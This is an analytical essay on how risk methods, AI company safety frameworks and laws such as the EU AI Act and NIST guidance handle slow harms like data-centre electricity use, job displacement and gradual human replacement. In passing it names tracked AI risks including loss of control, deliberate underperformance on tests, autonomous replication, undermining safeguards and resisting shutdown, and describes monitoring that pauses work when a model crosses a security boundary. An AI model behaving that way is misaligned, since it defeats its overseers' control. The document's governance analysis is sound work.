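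Forecasts become less reliable over longer horizons. An estimate of a data centre's emissions in its eighteenth year depends on how the grid generates electricity by then and whether the company still runs the site. Emergency planners have good reason to prefer a five-year horizon, because they need to know which supplies to stock and which teams to train now. But a list made for that purpose is misleading if someone reads it as a ranking of everything that could go wrong.

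### Discounting

Even an assessor who looks thirty years ahead may give later losses less weight. Economists convert a future sum into its present value by dividing it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years. They do this partly because money invested today grows, and partly because people in the future may be richer, so a given loss would hurt them less. Whether harm to future people should count for less simply because it happens later is a separate, moral question.

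At a discount rate of 3%, a loss of $100 billion thirty years from now has a present value of about $41 billion. At 7%, its present value is about $13 billion, or about a third as much. Both figures fall below a $100 billion threshold.

Discounting the $5 billion yearly loss at 3% also extends the time it takes to total $100 billion from 20 years to 31. At 7%, the total never reaches $100 billion, because even an endless series of such losses is worth only about $71 billion today.

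Discount rates and time horizons both reduce the weight given to future harms. At a 7% discount rate, a loss in year six counts for about two thirds of its full value, whereas a five-year horizon excludes it entirely. A reader can at least see the discount rate in the calculation and challenge it.

### General criticisms of scores and matrices, and the replies

The ratings in both methods are ordinal, so they rank things without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. Krisper points out that addition and multiplication have no defined meaning on such scales. People would hesitate to multiply "high risk" by "low severity", but they readily multiply 3 by 1 when the numbers stand for those words.

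The electricity example shows how large this distortion can be. If the chatbot answers ten million requests a day, it answers about 36.5 billion in ten years. The electricity use in the ten-year row is therefore about 36.5 billion times that in the one-request row, but the score is only seven times as high.

Multiplication can also give very different failures the same score. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, compares a failure rated 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection with one rated 3, 8 and 10. Both score 240, although the first can kill a customer and the second causes a minor annoyance at worst. The older rules required manufacturers to attend to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its score. A joint handbook from the German and North American car industries has since replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority", which gives most weight to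 severity, then to occurrence and then to detection. Electricity use is easy to detect, and under the new system that would lower its priority less. The change would not help a team that still rated severity one request at a time or never listed electricity use.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed risk matrices mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. It can also give identical ratings to risks of very different size. Matrices do worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that common harms tend to be small and rare ones large. Cox writes that they can then be "worse than useless" and lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. A list of AI risks that ranges from the electricity used for each request to a rare catastrophe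 could easily have this pattern.

Defenders of matrices mostly accept these flaws and point to other uses. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, includes Cox's objections among the tool's limits, but finds matrices very effective for getting timely results from a workshop and for presenting data. *Safety Risk Matrices* (UK Ministry of Defence) likewise describes them as useful for drawing senior managers' attention to the main risks without giving them too much detail. These are better reasons for using a matrix to start a discussion than for using one to rank the risk of a data leak against the harms of a data centre.

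Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, note that most criticism of risk matrices concerns those with numerical scales, and that few researchers have studied more qualitative ones. They ran two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. Matrices did not always convey risks better than plain text. People understood them better when the labels showed how steeply the scale rises, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. This change is easy to make and would make it harder to overlook that one step up the scale can mean five times the harm, but it would not correct the scores of harms that the assessor has put in the wrong cell.

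Krisper would replace scores with estimates in real units, such as dollars or litres, each with a range of uncertainty. A computer then draws values from these ranges thousands of times to show how likely losses of different sizes are. For the fuel leaks, a simple calculation in pounds is enough to correct the ranking. But he concedes that numerical methods can also omit an important factor, and that assessors may wait years to learn whether they were right, which is an especially serious problem for slow harms. Touzet and colleagues also favour numbers, but warn that people tend to trust precise figures more than the underlying assumptions justify.

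### Scoring accumulated harm

The simplest fix is to rate the total harm over a stated period, as in the ten-year row for electricity. This avoids the error in the fuel example, where someone rated each spill as though it were the only one. It also requires the team to write down the period and the number of users.

The team must then score direct failures over the same ten years. A non-robust model could miss many tumours in that time, and if that raised the severity from 8 to 10, the imaging model's score would rise from 240 to 300. Comparing ten years of electricity use with harm to a single patient would be as unfair as the usual method, but would give too much weight to electricity instead of the patient.

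The score also depends on whose contribution to the harm the team counts. One chatbot's emissions may deserve a severity of 7, one customer's share a 1, and the whole industry's a 9. A wide boundary shows how large the problem is, but it may describe a harm that the team can hardly affect. A narrow boundary matches the team's responsibility, but it lets every team report that its own part is negligible. Showing both figures would avoid the choice but would make the register longer and less tidy.

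### Analysing the surrounding organisation and society

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can find hazards even when no component has failed. Analysts draw the system as a set of control loops, in which people, organisations or machines give instructions and receive feedback. They then look for instructions that would be unsafe and feedback that is missing or late. Touzet and colleagues illustrate the method with the process for releasing a language model. In their example, an automated checker approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory procedure, while the human override is delayed.

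The same approach could cover the hypothetical data centre. The loops would include the company that chooses the model, the grid operator that approves the connection and the regulator that sets limits on the power station. Even with every machine working correctly, an analyst might notice that the team choosing the model never sees the emissions figures, or that the grid operator can approve each new connection without considering the total.

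*A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, a 2021 MIT thesis, combines STPA with a new version of the US military's risk matrix. The new version replaces probability with a measure of how effective the available countermeasures are. That could suit harms that are certain to occur, because those that nobody can reduce would presumably rank high.

People outside the engineering team can widen an analysis further. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) is a proposal for the Council of Europe in which affected people help to identify harms and judge their severity. The project team reassesses the impacts as the system and its surroundings change, and may have to show evidence for goals that include sustainability. People living near a power station could use this process to report its smoke as a harm without having to call it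 a malfunction.

This kind of analysis takes time and expertise. The template for the preliminary risk analysis alone takes up about 130 pages of the proposal by Leslie and colleagues, although they designed it as an interactive form and want the effort to be proportionate to the risk. One practitioner told Martelaro and colleagues that a company appreciated the thinking a new hazard analysis method encouraged, but that the method was too complicated for the team's schedule. Another described a designer whom colleagues usually left out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". A company that leaves out its own designer is unlikely to consult people who live nearby.

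### Separate registers for slow harms

The British government covers slow harms and acute risks in separate documents. Its National Risk Register lists the acute risks. *Climate Change* (Jarvis, 2025), a written answer to Parliament by the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis, defines these as discrete events that require an emergency response and are likely to occur over the next two to five years. *Chronic Risks Analysis* (UK Government), published in July 2025, covers 26 longer-term challenges, including climate change and the effects of AI.

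The government explains that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes the usual probabilistic assessments less effective. For each chronic risk, officials instead gathered evidence on the present situation and held workshops on possible futures. They then mapped how chronic and acute risks might affect each other. With this approach, officials don't have to invent a likelihood for something already under way, and they can assess slow harms without ranking them against floods and terrorist attacks.

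Harms from the same data centre can fall under different documents. The 2026 register added two risks to data infrastructure, one from cyber attack and one from other disruption. A data centre outage could therefore appear in the emergency register, but the centre's ordinary electricity use could not, because that use is not a discrete event. The two documents cover different kinds of risk, so this separation does not mean that officials consider the outage more harmful.

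Without a common scale, however, a minister with money for only one programme cannot use the two documents to decide which programme to fund. A separate register can also make it easier to deflect awkward questions. In February 2026 a minister was asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. His reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), pointed out that AI was already classed as a chronic risk. But a sudden loss of control would be an acute event, even if the growing reliance on AI that preceded it was chronic.

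The government has tried to connect its lists of acute and chronic risks. Officials responsible for an acute risk must now show how chronic risks, including AI and climate change, interact with it and make it worse. This brings a slow harm into emergency planning when it contributes to an emergency. A gradual fall in hiring that never contributes to an emergency would appear only in the chronic analysis, if at all.

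### Indicators with preset trigger levels

An organisation can also choose a measurement and decide in advance what it will do when the figure passes a certain level. Touzet and colleagues recommend developing risk indicators so that assessments can keep up with new information. They also outline a system in which regulators compare developers' risk estimates with preset limits. Their proposal concerns advanced AI in general, but the idea suits slow harms well because such harms have no clear date on which to act, and passing a limit provides one.

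Suppose a city's translation agencies used to hire 60 trainees a year and now hire 40. If the city had agreed to investigate whenever the number fell below 50, it would have started in the first year, without anyone having to identify a particular victim or wait for an agency to announce a closure. A company could likewise agree to review its choice of model if a chatbot's quarterly electricity use exceeded a fixed amount.

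A trigger depends on the quality of the data behind it. The number of trainees might fall because of a recession, so the city would still have to find out how much AI contributed. Somebody must also choose the trigger level, and Touzet and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how much risk to tolerate. If the limit applies to each site, ten data centres can all stay just below it while their combined demand keeps a power station open. A regional limit would cover their combined demand, but then the operators would have to agree on who should cut back, or a regulator would have to decide.

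## How AI companies choose which severe risks to track

Several AI companies already use preset thresholds, but these apply to a model's abilities, not to electricity use or hiring. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company's policy calls for safeguards before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists nine companies with such thresholds, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

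### OpenAI's definition of severe harm and its five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) describes how the company picks the abilities it tests for. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI has since announced that it will revise the framework, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in November 2026, still uses the same three categories.

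Each category has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the "Critical" level opens a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development too, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The definition has no time limit and does not require a single event, so a loss that builds up over decades could qualify.

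Severity is only one of the five criteria that a capability must meet before OpenAI tracks it:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of what models can do closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the level just described.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no access to the most advanced AI.
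- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

### The criteria applied to electricity, jobs and human replacement

OpenAI's categories are capabilities, meaning things a model can do. Electricity use is not a capability, so it is excluded before the criteria are applied. The verdicts below cover how the criteria would treat electricity use, mass job displacement and gradual human replacement if OpenAI considered adding them. They are based on the wording of the criteria, not on any assessment by OpenAI.

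| Criterion | Data-centre electricity use | Mass job displacement | Gradual human replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it, on argument alone |
| Measurable | Fails | Partly meets it | Fails |
| Severe | Depends on whose use, over how long | Depends on whether gains offset losses | Only if it causes deaths, injuries or economic loss |
| Net new | Fails | Probably meets it | Meets it |
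| Instantaneous or irremediable | Emissions may meet it, bills do not | Depends on speed and on the remedies | Meets it if people cannot reverse the process |

Plausibility is the easiest test to meet because it requires only an identifiable path to harm. The smoke from the hypothetical data centre's power station and the fall in hiring at the translation agencies both have one. Human replacement might happen through competition, with each firm or ministry handing decisions to AI because its rivals have done so. Like an AI-designed pandemic, this process can be plausible even though nobody has observed it from start to finish.

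All three harms fare worse on the measurability criterion. An electricity meter is more exact than any test of a model's knowledge of biology, but it does not measure what a model can do. Energy per request would not track environmental harm closely either, because that harm also depends on how many people use the model and how the grid generates its power.

Job displacement meets this criterion better, and the companies' existing thresholds show how a test for it might work. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for models that could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. Both thresholds measure how much human work AI could do. The companies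 adopted them because faster AI research could outrun human oversight, not to protect engineers' jobs. They could easily devise a similar test for accountants, but it would show only whether a model could do the work. Whether firms then dismissed their accountants would depend on prices, law and the demand for accounts.

No test of a model could predict whether a country's courts and ministries will come to defer to it. The risk of human replacement therefore fails the measurability criterion, even if the argument for that risk is sound.

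Whether electricity use counts as severe depends on the period covered and whose contribution is counted, as its FMEA rating does, and OpenAI specifies neither. If pollution and warming from the whole industry's data centres cost a hypothetical $20 billion a year, the total would reach $200 billion in ten years. A company responsible for a fifth of the yearly cost would take fifty years to reach $200 billion by itself.

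OpenAI does not specify whether "economic damage" means losses alone or losses minus gains. The distinction hardly matters for a cyberattack, from which only the attackers gain, but it matters for job displacement. If a million workers each lost $50,000 a year for four years, their losses would total $200 billion. However, their former employers would save wages, and customers might pay lower prices. If those gains were subtracted, mass job displacement might not count as damage at all.

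If human replacement left a population with no influence over its government but still healthy and prosperous, it would not count as a severe harm, because the definition covers only death, injury and financial loss. If AI systems later neglected people's basic needs, the resulting deaths would count.

Electricity use most clearly fails the net-new criterion because a gas-fired power station produces the same pollution whether it supplies a data centre or a steelworks, and both existed in 2021. Mass job displacement is less clear. Machines and software have always taken over some tasks, but no employer in 2021 could have bought software that drafted and translated contracts and wrote working code for a small monthly fee, and the criterion explicitly covers scale and cost. Human replacement meets the criterion because the software of 2021 could not have run a government ministry.

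A harm meets the last criterion if it is either immediate or irremediable, so a slow harm can still qualify. Part of the harm from electricity use may count as irremediable, because carbon dioxide goes on warming the climate for centuries and deaths from lung disease cannot be reversed. Higher household bills do not, because a regulator can lower them or compensate the people who paid. A sudden wave of layoffs would be immediate, but a slow fall in hiring would qualify only if it were irremediable. That depends on whether government remedies such as benefits and retraining could cope with the number of people affected. Gradual human replacement meets this criterion most clearly if people lose the economic and political power to regain control of decisions, because no feasible remedy would then remain, however slowly they had lost it.

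None of the three harms clearly meets all five criteria. Mass job displacement comes closest. Electricity use is the furthest from meeting them, although it is the only one certain to be happening already.

That doesn't fully explain why human replacement is missing. OpenAI also has "Research Categories" for capabilities that fall short of the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, including some that nobody can yet measure rigorously. The five categories are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. A capability to take over the work of institutions might belong there. The current categories do not cover officials willingly handing over their work to models that follow instructions, though OpenAI could reply that autonomy and replication already cover the most dangerous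 cases, in which a model acts without direction or resists shutdown.

### The reason for a high bar

OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set a high bar so that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers many harms below that level. Anthropic likewise wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, describes the protective measures as aimed at high-severity harms, especially to national security and public safety.

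This is a sensible reason, because the procedures for tracked risks are demanding. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the company's safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively rule it a false alarm within 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. Staff paged about routine electricity use would soon stop responding promptly.

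But wanting to focus on the gravest risks justifies only the severity criterion. The net-new and "instantaneous or irremediable" criteria select harms by kind instead of size. A sudden loss of $200 billion could qualify even though a slow, reversible loss of $900 billion would not.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defends those criteria better, presenting all five as reasons to prepare in advance. If a harm is gradual and reversible, somebody can respond after it has begun. If it is familiar, an institution such as an environmental regulator may already be dealing with it. Both assumptions are reasonable for a power station's smoke in a country with an effective regulator, but weaker where nobody measures the harm or nobody has the authority to stop it.

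OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that the company mitigates each risk according to its impact and "how much we can affect it today". OpenAI can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but it cannot decide how many trainees a translation agency takes on. This helps explain why job displacement is missing from the framework. The explanation is less convincing for electricity, since a developer has considerable control over the size of its models and where it buys power.

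### Other company frameworks

Anthropic's policy, whose current version took effect in July 2026, gives no figure for deaths or financial losses. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Those words could cover human replacement and perhaps unemployment severe enough to bring down governments. The policy's thresholds are narrower and concern chemical and biological weapons, AI systems able to carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields where rapid progress could upset the balance of power between states. Energy is one of the fields named, but this refers to energy research, not to data centres' energy use.

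Meta's February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. To be included, an outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI acknowledges that it based its own criteria partly on Meta's. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covered more risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. Neither Meta nor Google DeepMind set a threshold for emissions or employment.

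A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. When OpenAI (2026) announced it in May 2026, the company wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

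The thresholds are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, but the words "single incident" make the test harder for slow harms to meet. Suppose air pollution from power stations that serve data centres killed 200 people a year for twenty years. The 4,000 deaths would be severe under the Preparedness Framework, but they would not meet the single-incident test because no one incident would have killed more than 50 people. An explosion that killed 60 people would meet that test but would not be severe under the Preparedness Framework.

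Besides the single-incident clause, the definition includes other foreseeable and material risks of severe harm. OpenAI currently derives four categories from it: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This probably excludes a society that could switch off its AI systems at any time but has come to depend on them too heavily to do so.

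In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion risks out of its Preparedness Framework, planning to handle them through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. A related category, harmful manipulation, now appears in the framework that OpenAI wrote for legal compliance, even though the company calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A company can therefore include a risk that it does not yet know how to measure before release, and OpenAI could do the same for job displacement, at least as a subject for monitoring.

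### Work outside the frameworks, and whether it can delay a release

Anthropic states that it also considers non-catastrophic risks important, and that its usage policy and societal impacts research address other concerns. Since 2025 it has published the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the tasks people use its models for. OpenAI also has an economic research programme. Its public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) puts the workforce transition under "AI resilience in a changing world" and AI infrastructure and energy under another heading, both separate from "Safety". The companies seem to be assigning these subjects to other teams, and partly to governments, rather than judging them unimportant.

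If OpenAI's tests place a model at the High level in a tracked category, the company has committed to holding the model back until the safeguards are good enough. Neither its framework nor Anthropic's sets a level of job losses or emissions that would hold a model back. If an economist at either company found that a new model would displace many bookkeepers, managers could choose to delay its release, but no published threshold would require them to.

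In August 2026 OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, one of the risks it tracks. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly for that reason and partly because of a security incident involving Hugging Face. It also put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The expanded monitoring uses extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitors. This takes electricity, so a safeguard against a direct harm adds to an indirect one. The added harm may well be justified, but the framework has no step for comparing the two.

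Crossing a threshold does not guarantee a delay either. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It does not unconditionally promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

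The same argument applies at least as strongly to job displacement. If Anthropic withheld a model to protect bookkeepers, their employers could buy a rival's model, and the bookkeepers would be no better off, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective would predict. Electricity use is somewhat different because a company that runs a smaller model or buys cleaner power reduces its own emissions whatever its competitors do, unless its customers leave for a supplier that uses more electricity.

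### Audits of what companies disclose

Outsiders could put pressure on a company even without a threshold if they knew how its models harm society. They would usually look for this in the system card released with a model. The first ten sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover topics including health, hallucinations, alignment and the monitoring of the model's reasoning, but none is about energy or employment.

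*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 183 post-release evaluations, and drew on interviews with developers. It covered bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices, among other subjects. Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on environmental impact and bias. Academics and nonprofits covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly.

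Outside researchers with access to a chatbot can test it for bias, but only its developer can give an authoritative account of the infrastructure used to train it or the people who moderate its data. Developers said in interviews that they often gave these disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them. This is more direct evidence of their priorities than an omission from a system card, which might only mean that the figures appear elsewhere. However, it only shows how developers prioritise disclosure, and a company could cut its emissions without reporting them.

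The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, rated 13 companies' disclosures on a 100-point scale. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may come from changes to the questions and the addition of new companies. Ten of the 13 disclosed none of the key information on energy use, carbon emissions or water. IBM scored 95 overall, which suggests that companies can disclose much more than most do.

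### Costs that fall on outsiders

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the transaction that caused it. For example, a chatbot company and its customer agree on a price, but people who live near the power station supplying the company breathe the smoke. Because the company does not pay for the illness this causes, it has less reason to prevent it.

Suppose that switching to a smaller model would cost the company $2 million a year in lost sales, after savings on electricity, and would prevent $5 million of illness. Society would be $3 million better off, but the company would lose $2 million, so it has a financial reason to keep the larger model. If it had to pay for the illness, switching would save it $3 million. The company could keep the larger model even if nobody there had judged the illness unimportant.

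A data leak costs the company more directly, because customers leave, regulators impose fines and victims sue. The company may not bear the whole cost, but its share gives it a reason to test for leaks. It also pays its own power bill, so it gains from improving efficiency until further savings would cost more than they bring in.

Job displacement is a less standard externality than smoke. When a bookkeeper loses work because software has become cheaper, much of the loss is matched by a gain to employers or their customers. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, one that works through prices, and in a simple model of competitive markets it does not make the economy less efficient. The bookkeeper is still worse off, and compensation is usually a matter for governments. The developer also has less incentive to reduce this harm than a polluter has to reduce smoke, because its customers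 are often paying to save labour.

Externalities cannot explain the whole pattern, because the catastrophes that companies track would also mostly harm outsiders. A pandemic that began with a chatbot's advice would kill people who had never used the chatbot. But investigators might trace such a disaster to one company, which could then face ruin, while nobody can trace a particular case of lung disease to one company's data centre. The founders and staff of some AI companies also worried about catastrophic risks long before they had products to sell. For harms too diffuse to trace, a tax or legal duty that covers them could change a company's calculation.

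## How laws and public risk frameworks set their scope

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to record how much energy their models use, but it sets no limit on that energy. Its strictest duties apply only to what it calls systemic risks, a category that fits job displacement better than electricity use.

### Systemic risk and serious incidents in the EU AI Act

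Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effect must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models.

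Electricity use does not easily meet the first condition, because a data centre draws power whatever its models can do. The Act does count the computing used to train a model, which generally rises with electricity use, but only as a sign of what the model can do. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025), a model falls into the systemic-risk group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The law applies this threshold to each model separately. A company that trained 100 models with 10^24 operations each would therefore do about ten times as much computing as one that trained a single model just over the threshold, yet none of its models would reach it.

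Job displacement meets the first condition more easily. A more capable model can do more of a bookkeeper's work, and it reaches bookkeepers through accounting products that other firms build on it. The lost jobs are less certain to count as harm to society as a whole, since the definition does not mention employment, and employers and customers may gain from the automation.

The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents. It defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" makes this definition broader than the definition of failure that Gao and colleagues used with developers.

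Even so, there has to be an incident or a malfunction, which rules out the smoke from the hypothetical data centre's power station. A personnel system that illegally dismissed older workers could count as a breach of fundamental rights, but a lawful fall in hiring could not. The reporting deadlines also assume an event that can be dated. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide to the voluntary EU code that accompanies the Act, developers who follow the code have two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure.

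### Recording energy use

Developers must document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. This duty is separate from the rules on systemic risk and applies to many more models, though free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The Code of Practice provides a form for this documentation, which also covers licensing, training data and computing. Signatories keep the form for at least ten years and give it to the EU's AI Office when asked. The Code encourages but does not require them to publish it.

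The form could give regulators energy figures that most large developers do not publish, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the European Commission could begin enforcing the rules in August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The form requires developers to record their energy use, but not to reduce it or to assess or limit the harm it causes.

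Other EU laws cover part of what the Act leaves out. Operators of larger data centres must report their energy and water use, and fossil-fuelled power stations generally need allowances for the carbon dioxide they emit. The Act leaves further steps on AI's environmental impact to technical standards and voluntary codes of conduct.

The Act's detailed rules on work cover how AI treats people who have jobs or apply for them. The Act classes software as high-risk if it screens applicants or helps decide on dismissals, but not simply because it does work that people would otherwise be hired to do. A separate directive requires employers to consult workers' representatives before mass redundancies, whatever the cause. It would not help the would-be trainees in the translation example, because the agencies dismissed nobody.

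### What the Code of Practice makes signatories assess

The Commission released the Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can comply with the Act in other ways, but CSET explains that regulators will presume compliance if signatories follow the Code, which spares signatories paperwork and legal uncertainty. At that time, OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support, and Meta had said it would not sign.

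The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the models with systemic risk. Its first appendix specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Environmental harm and job displacement are not on this list. Earlier in the appendix is a long set of examples that signatories are to draw on when they look for other systemic risks, which includes the environment but not employment. The closest example to employment is "economic security", which a signatory could reasonably read as covering either mass unemployment or dependence on foreign suppliers. Two other examples, democratic processes and concentration of power, could cover parts of human replacement.

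The Code therefore requires signatories to consider environmental harm but lets them decide whether it is a systemic risk. A developer may conclude that it is not, and could reasonably argue that the harm is not specific to high-impact capabilities, as the definition requires. A developer could exclude job displacement on the same grounds, but nothing in the Code prompts developers to consider it.

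The appendix also lists characteristics that make a risk more likely to be systemic. One is speed, because a fast-moving risk can outpace the measures against it. Another is that the harm is difficult or impossible to reverse, which is true of carbon dioxide emissions and the gradual replacement of humans. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a similar pair of features for a risk to be tracked. Under the Code, these features make a risk more likely to qualify but aren't required, so a slow and reversible harm could still count as systemic.

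A signatory to the Code has little incentive to add risks to the compulsory list. According to CSET, once a developer identifies a systemic risk, it must write scenarios for it, estimate its probability and severity, and compare the estimate with limits that it set in advance. It is supposed to release the model only when every identified risk is acceptable. A developer that left environmental harm off its list would avoid these steps for that harm. The AI Office receives the developer's unredacted safety framework and could question the omission, but the public may see only a summary, or sometimes nothing. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to comply with the Code, currently has the same four categories as the compulsory list.

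The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed six main risks. Two of them, large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research, later lost this status. The final text includes non-discrimination among the examples to draw upon, and automated research among the model capabilities that may be a source of risk. Neither the environment nor employment was among the original six.

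According to the Code, its four compulsory risks were chosen partly by "taking into account international approaches". This lets a company run one set of tests for several countries, but a harm missing from earlier frameworks is likely to be missing from the next one too, even if no one has compared it with the risks they include. The Code treats environmental harm as optional and leaves part of it to other laws. It does not mention job displacement, and it does not rank either harm below cyberattacks.

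### The NIST framework and the AI Action Plan

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took almost the opposite approach. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, explicitly covers environmental harm but gives much less attention to jobs. It divides possible harms into those to people, organisations and ecosystems, and the last group includes harm to natural resources, the environment and the planet. It also recommends assessing and documenting the environmental impact of training and managing models.

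In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI that names environmental impacts as one of 12 risks. It suggests that organisations measure or estimate the energy and water they use to train, adapt and run models, and check whether any carbon offsets they buy work. A team that followed this advice would have a risk entry for its chatbot's electricity use, which failure mode and effects analysis would probably leave out.

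Job displacement is not among the profile's 12 risks. The profile mentions labour markets only as an example of effects that go beyond a single system or organisation. The omission may be because the profile mainly advises individual organisations, although NIST did include each organisation's contribution to warming, which also goes far beyond a single organisation. The profile leaves out human replacement because NIST limited the profile to risks with an existing evidence base and set aside speculative risks from future systems.

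In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration asked NIST to remove references to climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The request appears under a heading about free speech and American values, which does little to explain the removal of climate change. The section on data centres and power supply comes closer to explaining it. There the administration promises to "reject radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape" in order to build faster. Unlike the EU's omissions, this is a judgement about priorities, in which the administration put the speed of construction ahead of environmental limits.

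The plan did assign the subject of jobs to another institution. It proposed a research hub at the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on the labour market, and asked the government's statistical agencies to contribute data. This research would not in itself prevent job losses, but a labour department is better placed to do it than a team that tests chatbots.

The effect on NIST's framework would depend on how the agency carried out the request. Deleting the words "climate change" would not by itself remove the advice to measure energy and water. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) still cited the original version in autumn 2026, in a survey of public frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. This citation doesn't show how far NIST had got with a revision, and even an unrevised framework carries less weight when the government that issued it has disowned part of its content.

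### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, says the rules are not legally binding.

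These commitments concern how a company checks its own systems, and the two reporters don't list emissions or employment among the subjects covered. On the same occasion, the administration backed more data centres, which would increase energy use, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

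The accord's scope will depend partly on standards that do not exist yet, because an audit covers what the auditor is told to examine. Reuters reported in December 2026 that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Those standards seem unlikely to include a board review of energy use, given the Action Plan's position on climate.

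### The International AI Safety Report

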